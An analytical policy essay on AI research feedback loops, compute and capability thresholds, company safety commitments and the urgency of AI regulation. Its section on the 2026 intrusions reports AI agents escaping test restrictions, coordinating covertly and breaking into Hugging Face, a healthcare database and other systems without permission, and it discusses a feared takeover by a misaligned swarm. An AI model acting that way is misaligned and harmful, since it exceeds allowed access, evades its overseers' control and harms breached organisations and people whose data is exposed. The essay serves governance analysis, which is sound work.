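In reality, the supply of chips grows. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which make AI more capable. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic loop together with a second loop, in which advances in one field of research help others. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other research led to infinite growth within six years.

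Eth and Davidson's acceleration would take months because it needs only software. The economic loop is slower because companies have to build factories, power stations and data centres, but it is much less vulnerable to a shortage of compute because it produces more compute. The six-year result is conditional on full automation of software research and is not an estimate of when that will happen. Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough, but sceptics doubt that it will.

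Loops can pass the threshold together when none would alone. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the research loop and the economic loops add up. If the only economic loop is the purchase of training compute, the condition becomes

$$\text{research loop} + 6.5\,y > 1$$

where $y$ is the percentage by which one more ECI point raises a company's budget. They do not put numbers into this version, but a rough attempt is possible. The leading companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the index rose by 14 to 15 points, so $y$ is at most about 7.6% if budgets follow revenue. The economic loop then contributes 0.49. Added to the 0.56 from the research loop, this gives 1.05, just over the threshold. With a twofold uplift instead of a fourfold one, the total is 0.77.

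The estimate of $y$ is probably much too high. It attributes all revenue growth to better capability, though many customers would have adopted AI even if the models had stopped improving. A company may also win revenue from a rival, which adds nothing to the industry's total. But the estimate leaves out investors, who supply most of the money that AI companies spend, and a better model could raise their willingness to invest by more than it raises revenue. The calculation can't establish that the threshold has been crossed, but it shows that a test of the research loop alone could miss a combined acceleration.

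The loop is weaker in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. In their review of the macroeconomics of AI, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would dramatically raise economic growth, while automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone. Politics can also weaken the loop. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

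### Measurements that would settle the question

The useful figures that are easiest to collect are already in the companies' accounts: the shares of each company's research budget spent on staff, on compute for experiments and on running AI researchers. These shares determine how fast research effort has grown, and therefore the return to research. The share spent on running AI researchers, which no company publishes, also gives the separate check on $\rho$.

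A randomized trial would measure $\rho$ directly. A company could give its newest model to a random half of its research teams and keep the rest on the previous model for a few months, with staff and experimental compute held equal. If the models are five ECI points apart and the gain is at the threshold of 15% per point, teams with the newest model should achieve as much as they would with the previous model and 2.2 times the staff and compute. At 9% per point, the multiple is 1.5. These differences are large enough that the trial wouldn't have to be very precise.

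The trial would have to measure research progress, such as the training compute that a team's discoveries save, because counting finished tasks would bring back the problem with uplift. Teams also share ideas, which would make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is. And a company in a close race may not want to keep its best model from half its researchers.

Companies could find out how far extra labour can replace experiments by varying the two independently between teams. That is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of extra staff, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Measuring algorithmic gains at several scales would show whether the gains depend on larger training runs. Ord also proposes that companies report their generation times, since these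 limit how fast any acceleration can go.

Even complete figures from one company could be misleading. Burtsev shows that several companies can together exceed the threshold when each is below it alone, because an improvement at one raises productivity at the others. If the product inside each of two companies is 0.7, and an improvement at either adds 0.4 at the other, the product for the pair is 1.1. Measuring the product for the pair requires data from both companies and an estimate of how quickly ideas pass between them.

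## Measurements as thresholds in law and company policy

Nobody has measured the feedback loop in AI research well enough to say how close it is to sustaining itself. Lawmakers and companies have still had to set thresholds, which are values of a measured quantity above which duties begin. Laws mostly use training compute, while companies mostly use tests of what a model can do.

### Why laws count training compute

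A developer can calculate training compute before the model exists. At six operations per parameter per token, training 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. That number is informative because scaling laws relate it to the model's average loss. The developer can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a trained model, and by then someone could already have stolen it.

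The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's official copy of *Article 51*. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* set their thresholds at $10^{26}$ FLOP, a figure that had appeared in a 2023 federal executive order.

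| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (FLOP) | $10^{25}$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| Duties above it | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
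| Extra duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | No revenue test | Publish and follow a safety framework; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | As in California, and register with the state |
| Status in December 2026 | In force; the July 2026 amendments kept the figure | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Exceeding the EU's compute threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing one. The duty to notify can start before training ends, because Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives a developer two weeks after it learns that a model will exceed the threshold.

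The state laws are narrower. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so incident reports may give little early warning.

New York is still setting up its system. It opened a registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and a week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state originally used compute to decide which developers counted as large, but an amendment replaced that test with the revenue test. A well-funded start-up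 with few sales can therefore train a model above $10^{26}$ FLOP without having to publish a safety framework.

### A first filter and its critics

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They admit that compute is a crude proxy for risk. Compute predicts a model's loss more reliably than loss predicts its abilities, and risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. But compute is easy to calculate, and the companies that rent out chips can check it without seeing the model. Developers also can't reduce it without making the model worse, unless they find better methods.

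They therefore conclude that compute should determine which models get a closer look, and that tests of those models should determine which safeguards they need. A crude measure is acceptable if it triggers only light duties and the developer can later show that those duties are unnecessary. EU law already takes a similar approach by requiring risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise holds that compute thresholds can't replace thresholds based on capability or risk.

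Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She observed that no government had explained why it chose $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$, and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She also pointed out that some small models beat much larger ones, as when Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion.

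The comparison of model sizes is a weaker argument than it seems, because the laws count compute, not parameters. A small model trained on more text can use as much compute as a large one, as Chinchilla did when it outperformed Gopher. Hooker's objection to the specific numbers is harder to answer, since even Heim and Koessler say that the right level is very uncertain.

### Efficiency and inference

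Algorithmic progress complicates both positions. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which is near the low end of current estimates, a capability that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP today will take about $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ in three years, less than was used to train Chinchilla in 2022. The price would fall even faster. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a $10^{25}$ FLOP run at about $7 million and report that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At those rates, the same capability would cost under $100,000 after three years.

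This seems to call for a lower threshold, but the growth of training runs is a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP and 81 would exceed $10^{26}$. If the threshold stayed fixed, regulators would have to supervise many models that were well behind the leading ones.

Which way the threshold should move depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model able to do a particular harm has to fall from $10^{25}$ to $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ in three years. One meant for watching the most advanced models for abilities nobody has seen before has to keep up with the largest training runs. Heim and Koessler report that these grew about fourfold a year, and at that rate the threshold would rise to $6.4 \times 10^{26}$ over the same three years. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of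 more than 1,700, so no single number can work for both purposes.

The laws focus mainly on the most advanced models. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those models, and the Commission can change the threshold to reflect the state of the art. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition in the state's law so that it covers models at the frontier. The state's legislature acknowledged that less advanced models might also become dangerous and need another law.

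Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several risk measures. The percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but the threshold would stop covering older capabilities as the cutoff rose. Because the cutoff would depend on the year's other models, a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its own model would be above it.

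Neither the EU Act nor the state laws count inference compute, which a customer spends running the finished model. Recital 111 of the EU Act covers work done to improve a model "prior to deployment". The state laws count the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Yet using more inference compute to make repeated attempts can more than triple the share of problems a model solves. This can help an attacker trying to break into a computer, who can usually tell which attempt worked.

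Heim and Koessler expected changes after pretraining to matter less than they have. They estimated that such changes could improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute, but thought them unlikely to let a model skip several generations. They therefore advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, noting that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. Some models have since used far more than that for reinforcement learning, so the legislators were right to include it.

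A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this may give the small model comparable abilities while keeping it below the threshold. The EU recital partly addresses this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the state definitions don't mention.

These facts weaken the case for using a threshold to declare models safe more than the case for using one to find the largest developers. A company that spends heavily on inference has probably also trained very large models, so the threshold will usually catch it. The threshold is much less likely to catch a small model that thousands of people can download, improve and run for longer. Hooker is right about such models, and Heim and Koessler's defence holds only if regulators have some other way to find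 them.

### Capability thresholds in company policies

A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two for cyberattacks. A model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. An internal advisory group reviews the test results and recommends a level, and the company's leaders decide. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

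In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cyber for the first time, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it confirmed that level in *Path to Astra*. It still released Astra, but limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The threshold changed how OpenAI released the model, but the company wrote the definition, made the final decision and judged its own safeguards. It also had only about seven months between the two levels to prepare.

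Anthropic's threshold for research automation is harder to test. It is met if AI has at least doubled the pace of the company's progress compared with what it would have been without AI. Anthropic decides whether it has met the threshold, and in August and September 2026 it said it had not. In the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the corresponding threshold was two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in a single year. If that threshold had been reached, Anthropic would have needed security good enough to stop a state from stealing the model.

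No one can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. METR estimated that the company's capability index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the trigger value. The comparison was also with an earlier period in which AI already helped somewhat. That earlier help might, for example, have made progress 1.2 times as fast. In that case, if AI caused all of the later increase, its total effect is about 2.3, which is above the trigger value, but if it caused two thirds, the total is about 1.9, which is below.

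### Conditional commitments

OpenAI's levels are an example of a conditional commitment, a promise to take a stated action if a measurement reaches a stated value. The developer can continue until there is evidence of danger, so people who disagree about how soon the danger will come can still agree to the commitment. It works only if the test gives enough warning, the trigger value is clear and someone can enforce the response.

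A trigger has to be set early enough to allow for both the gap between tests and the time it takes to build safeguards. Suppose a model would become dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, and horizons double every four months. If the company tests every two months and needs six months to prepare, it needs eight months' warning, which is two doublings, so the trigger should be 10 hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the company would also have to state in advance whether the best estimate or the upper end counts. If the dangerous ability appears as suddenly as scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose, even a carefully chosen trigger may come too late.

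A company's promise is hard to enforce when the company can rewrite it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A promise that binds only one company is hard to keep because a company that stops alone may fall behind while its rivals create the same risk.

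New York's law will make some of these promises enforceable. From January 2027, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million the first time a large developer breaks its own safety framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The original law set penalties ten times as high. For a company just above the revenue limit, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for OpenAI or Anthropic it is trivial. The law lets each company choose its own trigger values and change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because companies write the promises they can be penalized for breaking, they have a reason to keep them vague.

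Commitments on research automation are the least developed, because Anthropic and OpenAI publish measures of it without trigger values, as Bodkin and colleagues objected in October 2026. Anthropic's doubling criterion partly answers this objection, but the company has not said how its published figures, such as the share of work that Claude leads, would show that the criterion had been met. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that recent serious incidents involved models the companies had not yet released. Duties that start at release would not have covered those models.

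Choosing a threshold is difficult. Bodkin and colleagues describe a survey of 25 AI researchers in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but researchers also doubted that anyone could define an effective limit. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion people fear. That is a good objection to a single trigger for the whole risk, but a narrower trigger can still be useful. For example, a company could promise that if independent auditors find serious faults in more than 2% of released AI-written code, a second person will review every change until the rate falls. Chan and colleagues had already proposed recording such defects.

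Regulators could also limit the inputs to research. Bodkin and colleagues cite proposals to cap the compute that companies use to make models more capable, or to make companies wait before using a new model in their own research. A regulator could check either limit without measuring how much of the research AI does. But the limits would slow every company equally, including one whose staff still understood all of their AI's work.

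## Whether the measurements show that governance is urgent

A good rule can still arrive too late. Let $L$ be the time it takes to put a measure in place, and $W$ the warning before anyone needs it. Action is urgent when

$$L \geq W$$

and delay is costly. Suppose a town's engineers expect the river to rise above the flood wall in 18 months. A higher wall takes two years to build, so the town should have started already, but sandbags take a day to lay and can wait. The same evidence can make one measure urgent and another premature.

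The EU AI Act shows how long the lead time can be. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, about 63 months later. Over 63 months, time horizons would double about 16 times at the recent pace of one doubling every four months, or nine times at one every seven months, which is closer to the average since 2019. The 63-month figure slightly overstates the delay, because lawmakers added the separate rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and developers had to comply a year before the Commission could fine them.

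A count of doublings doesn't measure harm. A model is no more dangerous when its horizon rises from one minute to two, but a rise from 20 hours to 40 might let it finish an attack it couldn't finish before. Harm also depends on who uses the model and how fast defenders use the same model to repair their systems. Sixteen doublings from a 40-hour horizon would give about 1,300 years of full-time work, and nobody knows how to test a model on a task of that length. Some laws would also go out of date sooner than others. A list of forbidden abilities might be out of date after two doublings, while a duty to report incidents would be as useful after 16 as it was before.

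### Five premises

The argument that measurements make governance urgent has five premises, which rest on different kinds of support.

| Premise | What researchers have measured | What they extrapolate | Judgement of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities will keep rising | Past gains in loss, scores and time horizons | Continued supply of chips, money and better methods | None |
| Some of them will be dangerous | Cyber tests and real intrusions | Much larger attacks, biological weapons | How much risk to accept |
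| They may come with little warning | Jumps in scores, forecasts that missed | That dangerous abilities will behave like benchmark tasks | None |
| Feedback may shorten the time | AI's present help with research | The future strength of the loop | None |
| Acting early costs less than acting late | Very little | The size of the harm and the cost of the rules | How to weigh lives, lost benefits and freedom |

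The argument for urgency depends on rising capabilities, some danger and the comparison of costs. The other two premises, that progress is uneven and that AI speeds up research, only reduce the warning time. If a law takes five years and the danger is three years away, the law will be late even if progress is smooth and AI contributes nothing to research.

### Predictable investment and unpredictable abilities

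Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic combined the first three premises into one argument in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They observed that general performance improves so regularly with compute that a company can calculate what a larger model will cost and roughly how much better it will perform, which makes the investment less risky. Single abilities are harder to predict, just as one day's weather is harder to forecast than a season's average. Companies therefore have good reason to build larger models quickly, even though they can't fully predict what those models will be able to do.

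Investors behaved as this argument predicts. By early 2022, companies in the United States, Britain, Israel, China and South Korea had announced models at least as large as GPT-3. The evidence that capabilities appear unexpectedly was weaker. Two of the three jumps that Ganguli and colleagues described were in addition and exam questions, and researchers later disputed whether jumps on these tasks come from the way answers are scored. In the third, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose very little as model size increased a hundredfold, then went from 6% to 13% with the next doubling.

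In one experiment, researchers asked language models to predict which defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, a task the researchers thought no language model should do. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring program. When the description included the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.9 times for COMPAS. Accuracy rose gradually with model size, so anyone testing for this ability could have predicted it, but regulators can still be surprised by gradual progress on a task that nobody thought to test.

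The premise that capabilities will keep rising is the best supported of the five, at least for the next year or two. It is less secure when stated as a law. In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive capabilities behind the swings in public opinion. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, quotes the essay and comments that scaling laws are now supposed to be jagged in detail and smooth overall, and compares this to the way people reinterpreted Moore's law so that it would still hold. The complaint is fair, because no result can refute a trend if its supporters can switch to a different quantity whenever the current one departs from it. The argument for urgency doesn't depend on such a law, though, because it only requires capabilities to keep rising for about as long as legislation takes.

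### The intrusions of 2026

Evidence of danger now comes from incidents as well as forecasts. During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, the agents turned an internal software registry into a message board, used it to coordinate, and got around the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. They ran code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's live dataset service. Nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI admitted that it could have responded earlier to warning signs in the preceding weeks.

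OpenAI then began searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar activity and had notified more than 100 organisations by late September, The Business Times reported in *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. One of OpenAI's agents had hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. Google, Meta and Anthropic also acknowledged that their models had entered real systems without permission, and traced this to tests mistakenly left connected to the internet. Spain's data protection agency is investigating a reported breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and reached personal data, according to Townsend's *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (2026).

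For harms of this kind, no warning time is left, so $W$ is zero and every missing safeguard is already late. Its urgency then depends only on how much harm further delay would cause. Measures such as monitoring agents, isolating tests and reporting intrusions cost little compared with even a modest breach, and the case for them does not depend on extrapolation.

The incidents are much weaker evidence for expensive measures. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, but we can't tell how common incidents are without knowing the number of agent runs. For example, 30,000 incidents would be 3% of a million runs but only 0.003% of a billion. The count also can't show whether the problem is growing, because OpenAI found many of its cases only after it started looking. The word "incident" may cover anything from the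 use of an exposed password to a serious break-in, and the Hugging Face attack remained the worst case that OpenAI had identified.

The cause is also uncertain. ITPro observes that all the documented cases lacked monitoring and controls. If carelessness explains most of them, companies can fix the problem with ordinary security work, however capable the models become. Carelessness is a better explanation for an agent in a badly configured test than for 700 agents that worked together to escape, but even in OpenAI's case, better monitoring might have stopped the attack early.

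In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the Hugging Face attack was a preview. He granted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was extrapolating to an attack that is both larger and different in kind. Breaking into one company is far easier than holding millions of computers against everyone trying to win them back, and Amodei didn't explain how he reached the 6-to-12-month estimate. His claim is testable, since he named an outcome and a period.

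### How much warning to expect

Some forecasts have given more warning of AI progress than others. CSET describes competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, in which people staked money on language models' future benchmark scores. The forecasts made in 2021 for 2022 were far too low, but those made in 2022 for 2023 were much more accurate. CSET points out that predicting a model's effects in the world may be even harder than predicting its benchmark scores.

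Testing a finished model also takes time. After GPT-4's release, researchers took almost a year to design and run the RAND trial on biological attack plans. If models' time horizons doubled every four months, they would double about three times during such a trial, and the results would describe a model well behind the current ones.

Companies can be slow to disclose harm done by their AI agents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on 59 public incidents, collected by the company Manifold, in which agents did harm that their operators did not intend. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI security. Its list also leaves out incidents that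 never became public. The figures are probably too favourable as a result, because the median doesn't include incidents that companies hid completely.

Many people assume that sudden progress makes regulation urgent and smooth progress means it can wait. Neither inference is safe.

| | Reason to act now | Reason to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth progress | The date of the danger is roughly foreseeable, and may come before a law could | A regulator can follow the trend and act when it nears a set level |
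| Sudden progress | There may be no warning at all | Nobody knows which ability to regulate |

If a danger would arise at a time horizon of 160 hours, today's best model is at 40, and the horizon doubles steadily every four months, the danger is eight months away. A law that takes a year to pass would come four months too late, and the regularity of the trend makes this clear in advance. If a legislature instead expects a sudden jump but can't say in which ability, it might ban the wrong thing. It can still require developers to report incidents or create a power to shut a system down, because neither measure depends on guessing the ability. Unpredictability is therefore a much stronger reason to postpone specific rules than general ones.

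### What feedback does to the warning

A feedback loop can make governance more urgent long before the loop can sustain itself. Suppose a danger is four doublings away, at four months each. That gives 16 months' warning, enough for a law that takes a year. If progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, the ratio METR found in Anthropic's capability index, the warning falls to about eight and a half months, and the law would come too late even if progress sped up no further.

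Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loop at Anthropic was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but they found enough signs of strengthening that they would not rule out such acceleration in the near future. Amodei went further in his September essay, writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation. That same month, Anthropic reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's research pace. Both statements can be true only if the speedup Amodei described was less than a sustained doubling.

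Marcus and Naam doubt that benchmark trends reflect progress in real work, where reliability matters more. Their case is strong for work where every failure is expensive, including much of AI research. It is weaker for hacking, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. Slow progress in reliability may therefore hold back the economy and the feedback loop without delaying the cyber risk much.

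Faster research would also speed up defences, but perhaps not equally. Chan and colleagues argue that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, especially if models hide bad behaviour. In cybersecurity, the same ability to find flaws helps both attackers and defenders. The outcome depends on whether defenders can repair their systems before attackers exploit the flaws they find, which no current index of AI progress measures.

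### The price of acting early

The comparison between acting early and acting late can be written as an inequality. Let $c$ be the cost of a measure, $q$ the chance that it will prove necessary, and $H$ the harm it would prevent. If a government waits for proof, some share $m$ of that harm occurs before the measure takes effect. Acting now is cheaper on average if

$$c < q\,(c + mH)$$

The left side is the cost of acting now. The right side is the expected loss from waiting, because a government that waits pays for the measure and suffers the early harm only if the danger turns out to be real.

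When the warning is longer than the lead time, $m$ is zero, so the inequality can't hold for any $q$ below 1 and waiting is always better. If $m$ is 1 and there is a 10% chance of danger, acting now is worthwhile when the harm is more than nine times the cost of the measure. If the measure also has only an even chance of working, the harm has to be more than 19 times the cost. Someone can accept all the evidence of danger and still reasonably want to wait until it is clearer what would work.

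Amodei thinks that slowing AI made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because the models of the time could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone. Studying alignment on them, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a slowdown in 2023 would have spent time and money on studying the wrong models. A slowdown in 2026 could do the same if the models of 2028 fail in new ways.

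Measurement cannot determine the values of $c$ and $H$. Slower AI development might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay a cure. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, considers both possibilities. People who agree on every measurement may still disagree about how many years of lost medical progress a one per cent reduction in the risk of disaster would justify, or about who should decide.

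### How much evidence to wait for

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an evidence dilemma for governments. AI capabilities change faster than evidence about their risks arrives, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

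In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned against setting the standard of proof too high. They noted that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s delayed regulation partly by calling for more evidence. They argued that a government that wants evidence should begin with rules that produce it, and they listed 15 regulatory goals of that kind. The historical comparison can't show that today's sceptics are wrong, since some demands for evidence are sincere. But the case for such rules doesn't depend on the comparison, because nobody outside the AI companies can measure the feedback loop or count incidents per run without data that the companies now keep private.

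In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed that governments plan in advance which response should follow if a given capability or harm appears. Preparing a response early reduces $L$ without committing anyone to incur $c$. Bommasani and colleagues are often placed on the other side of this debate because they want policy to follow the science, but in practice the two groups disagree mainly about how much a government should do before the specified capability or harm appears. Both would start by requiring more information.

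Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the warning is short. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that a new ability changes society only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, which may take decades. Factories needed about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. On this view, lawmakers have time and should use it to make society more resilient and reduce their own uncertainty, while avoiding drastic limits on development. The argument is persuasive about jobs and medicine but less so about intrusions, since Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents to be attacked by them. Narayanan and Kapoor would respond by strengthening defences, but that also has to happen before an attack.

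Acting in haste also carries risks. Chan and colleagues note that rapid progress could push officials towards restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable, though it might also prompt useful reforms. Lawfare adds that many American bills treat AI as a fixed technology, so their definitions may not cover models released a few years later. It also quotes an earlier demand by Amodei that the search for evidence be honest enough to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger". Few existing measurements meet that standard. Counts of intrusions, for example, can only strengthen the case for danger unless someone also counts the runs in which an agent could have broken a rule and didn't.

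### The interests of the people who measure

Much of the evidence comes from companies with a financial interest in how people interpret it. Outlook India notes in *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a share offering when Amodei published his essay. Warning that a product may soon be dangerously powerful also promotes it. A coordinated slowdown could protect the leading companies, and Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that readers' views of the essay ranged from marketing to far too timid a response.

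A company gains from overstating what its models can do and how much they speed up its work, and from understating how often they escape control. Readers can therefore treat self-reported productivity gains as more likely too high than too low, and self-reported intrusions as a minimum. Evidence that goes against a company's interest deserves more weight. For example, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace, although that finding also spared it the duties that would apply at the threshold it set for itself.

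Amodei's plan begins with evaluators who work inside each company with employee-like access, and he names METR as an example. METR therefore has a stake in a plan that its own measurements help to justify. That is a reason to want more than one organisation doing this work, though not to dismiss METR's results, several of which embarrassed the companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in but says the evaluators do not have an employee's full access, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that written risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to game them.

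### Measures that could arrive in time

Amodei's 6-to-12-month period ends between March and September 2027. Anyone who takes his worry at face value can check which measures would be in force by then.

| Measure | Takes effect | By March 2027 | By September 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside safety auditors, requested by the White House | Companies to hire them by 31 December 2026 | Yes, if they comply | Yes, if they comply |
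| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Federal power to shut down AI systems | Rules due 90 days after enactment | If Congress acts by mid-December 2026 | If Congress acts by mid-June 2027 |
| Yearly independent audits in Illinois | 2028 | No | No |
| A new law as slow as the EU AI Act, proposed in January 2027 | April 2032 | No | No |

The measures most likely to be in time are also the mildest. The reports that New York's law requires would help officials understand an attack but might do little to stop one. The auditors follow from an accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September, and WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* describes the accord as voluntary. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) give the auditors' deadline in *The strongest AI bills yet*, and Tam gives the Illinois date in *United States*.

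Only Congress can create a power to stop a model. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. By December there were three serious proposals on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The Democrats won both houses in November, but Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), think the states may move faster.

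The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that Amodei gave the same delay as a reason for companies to set standards while legislators work. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier. He still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Of the five elements, speed limits affect $W$ most directly, because they lengthen the warning for every other measure. They are also the hardest to write, because someone has to choose which quantity to limit, and each available quantity has the faults of a time horizon, an index or a company's estimate of its own pace.

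The bill closest to the events of July shows how a quick response can fail to fit the problem. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, and Lieu hoped to pass it by the end of the year. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began in a structured test of a model that OpenAI had not released.
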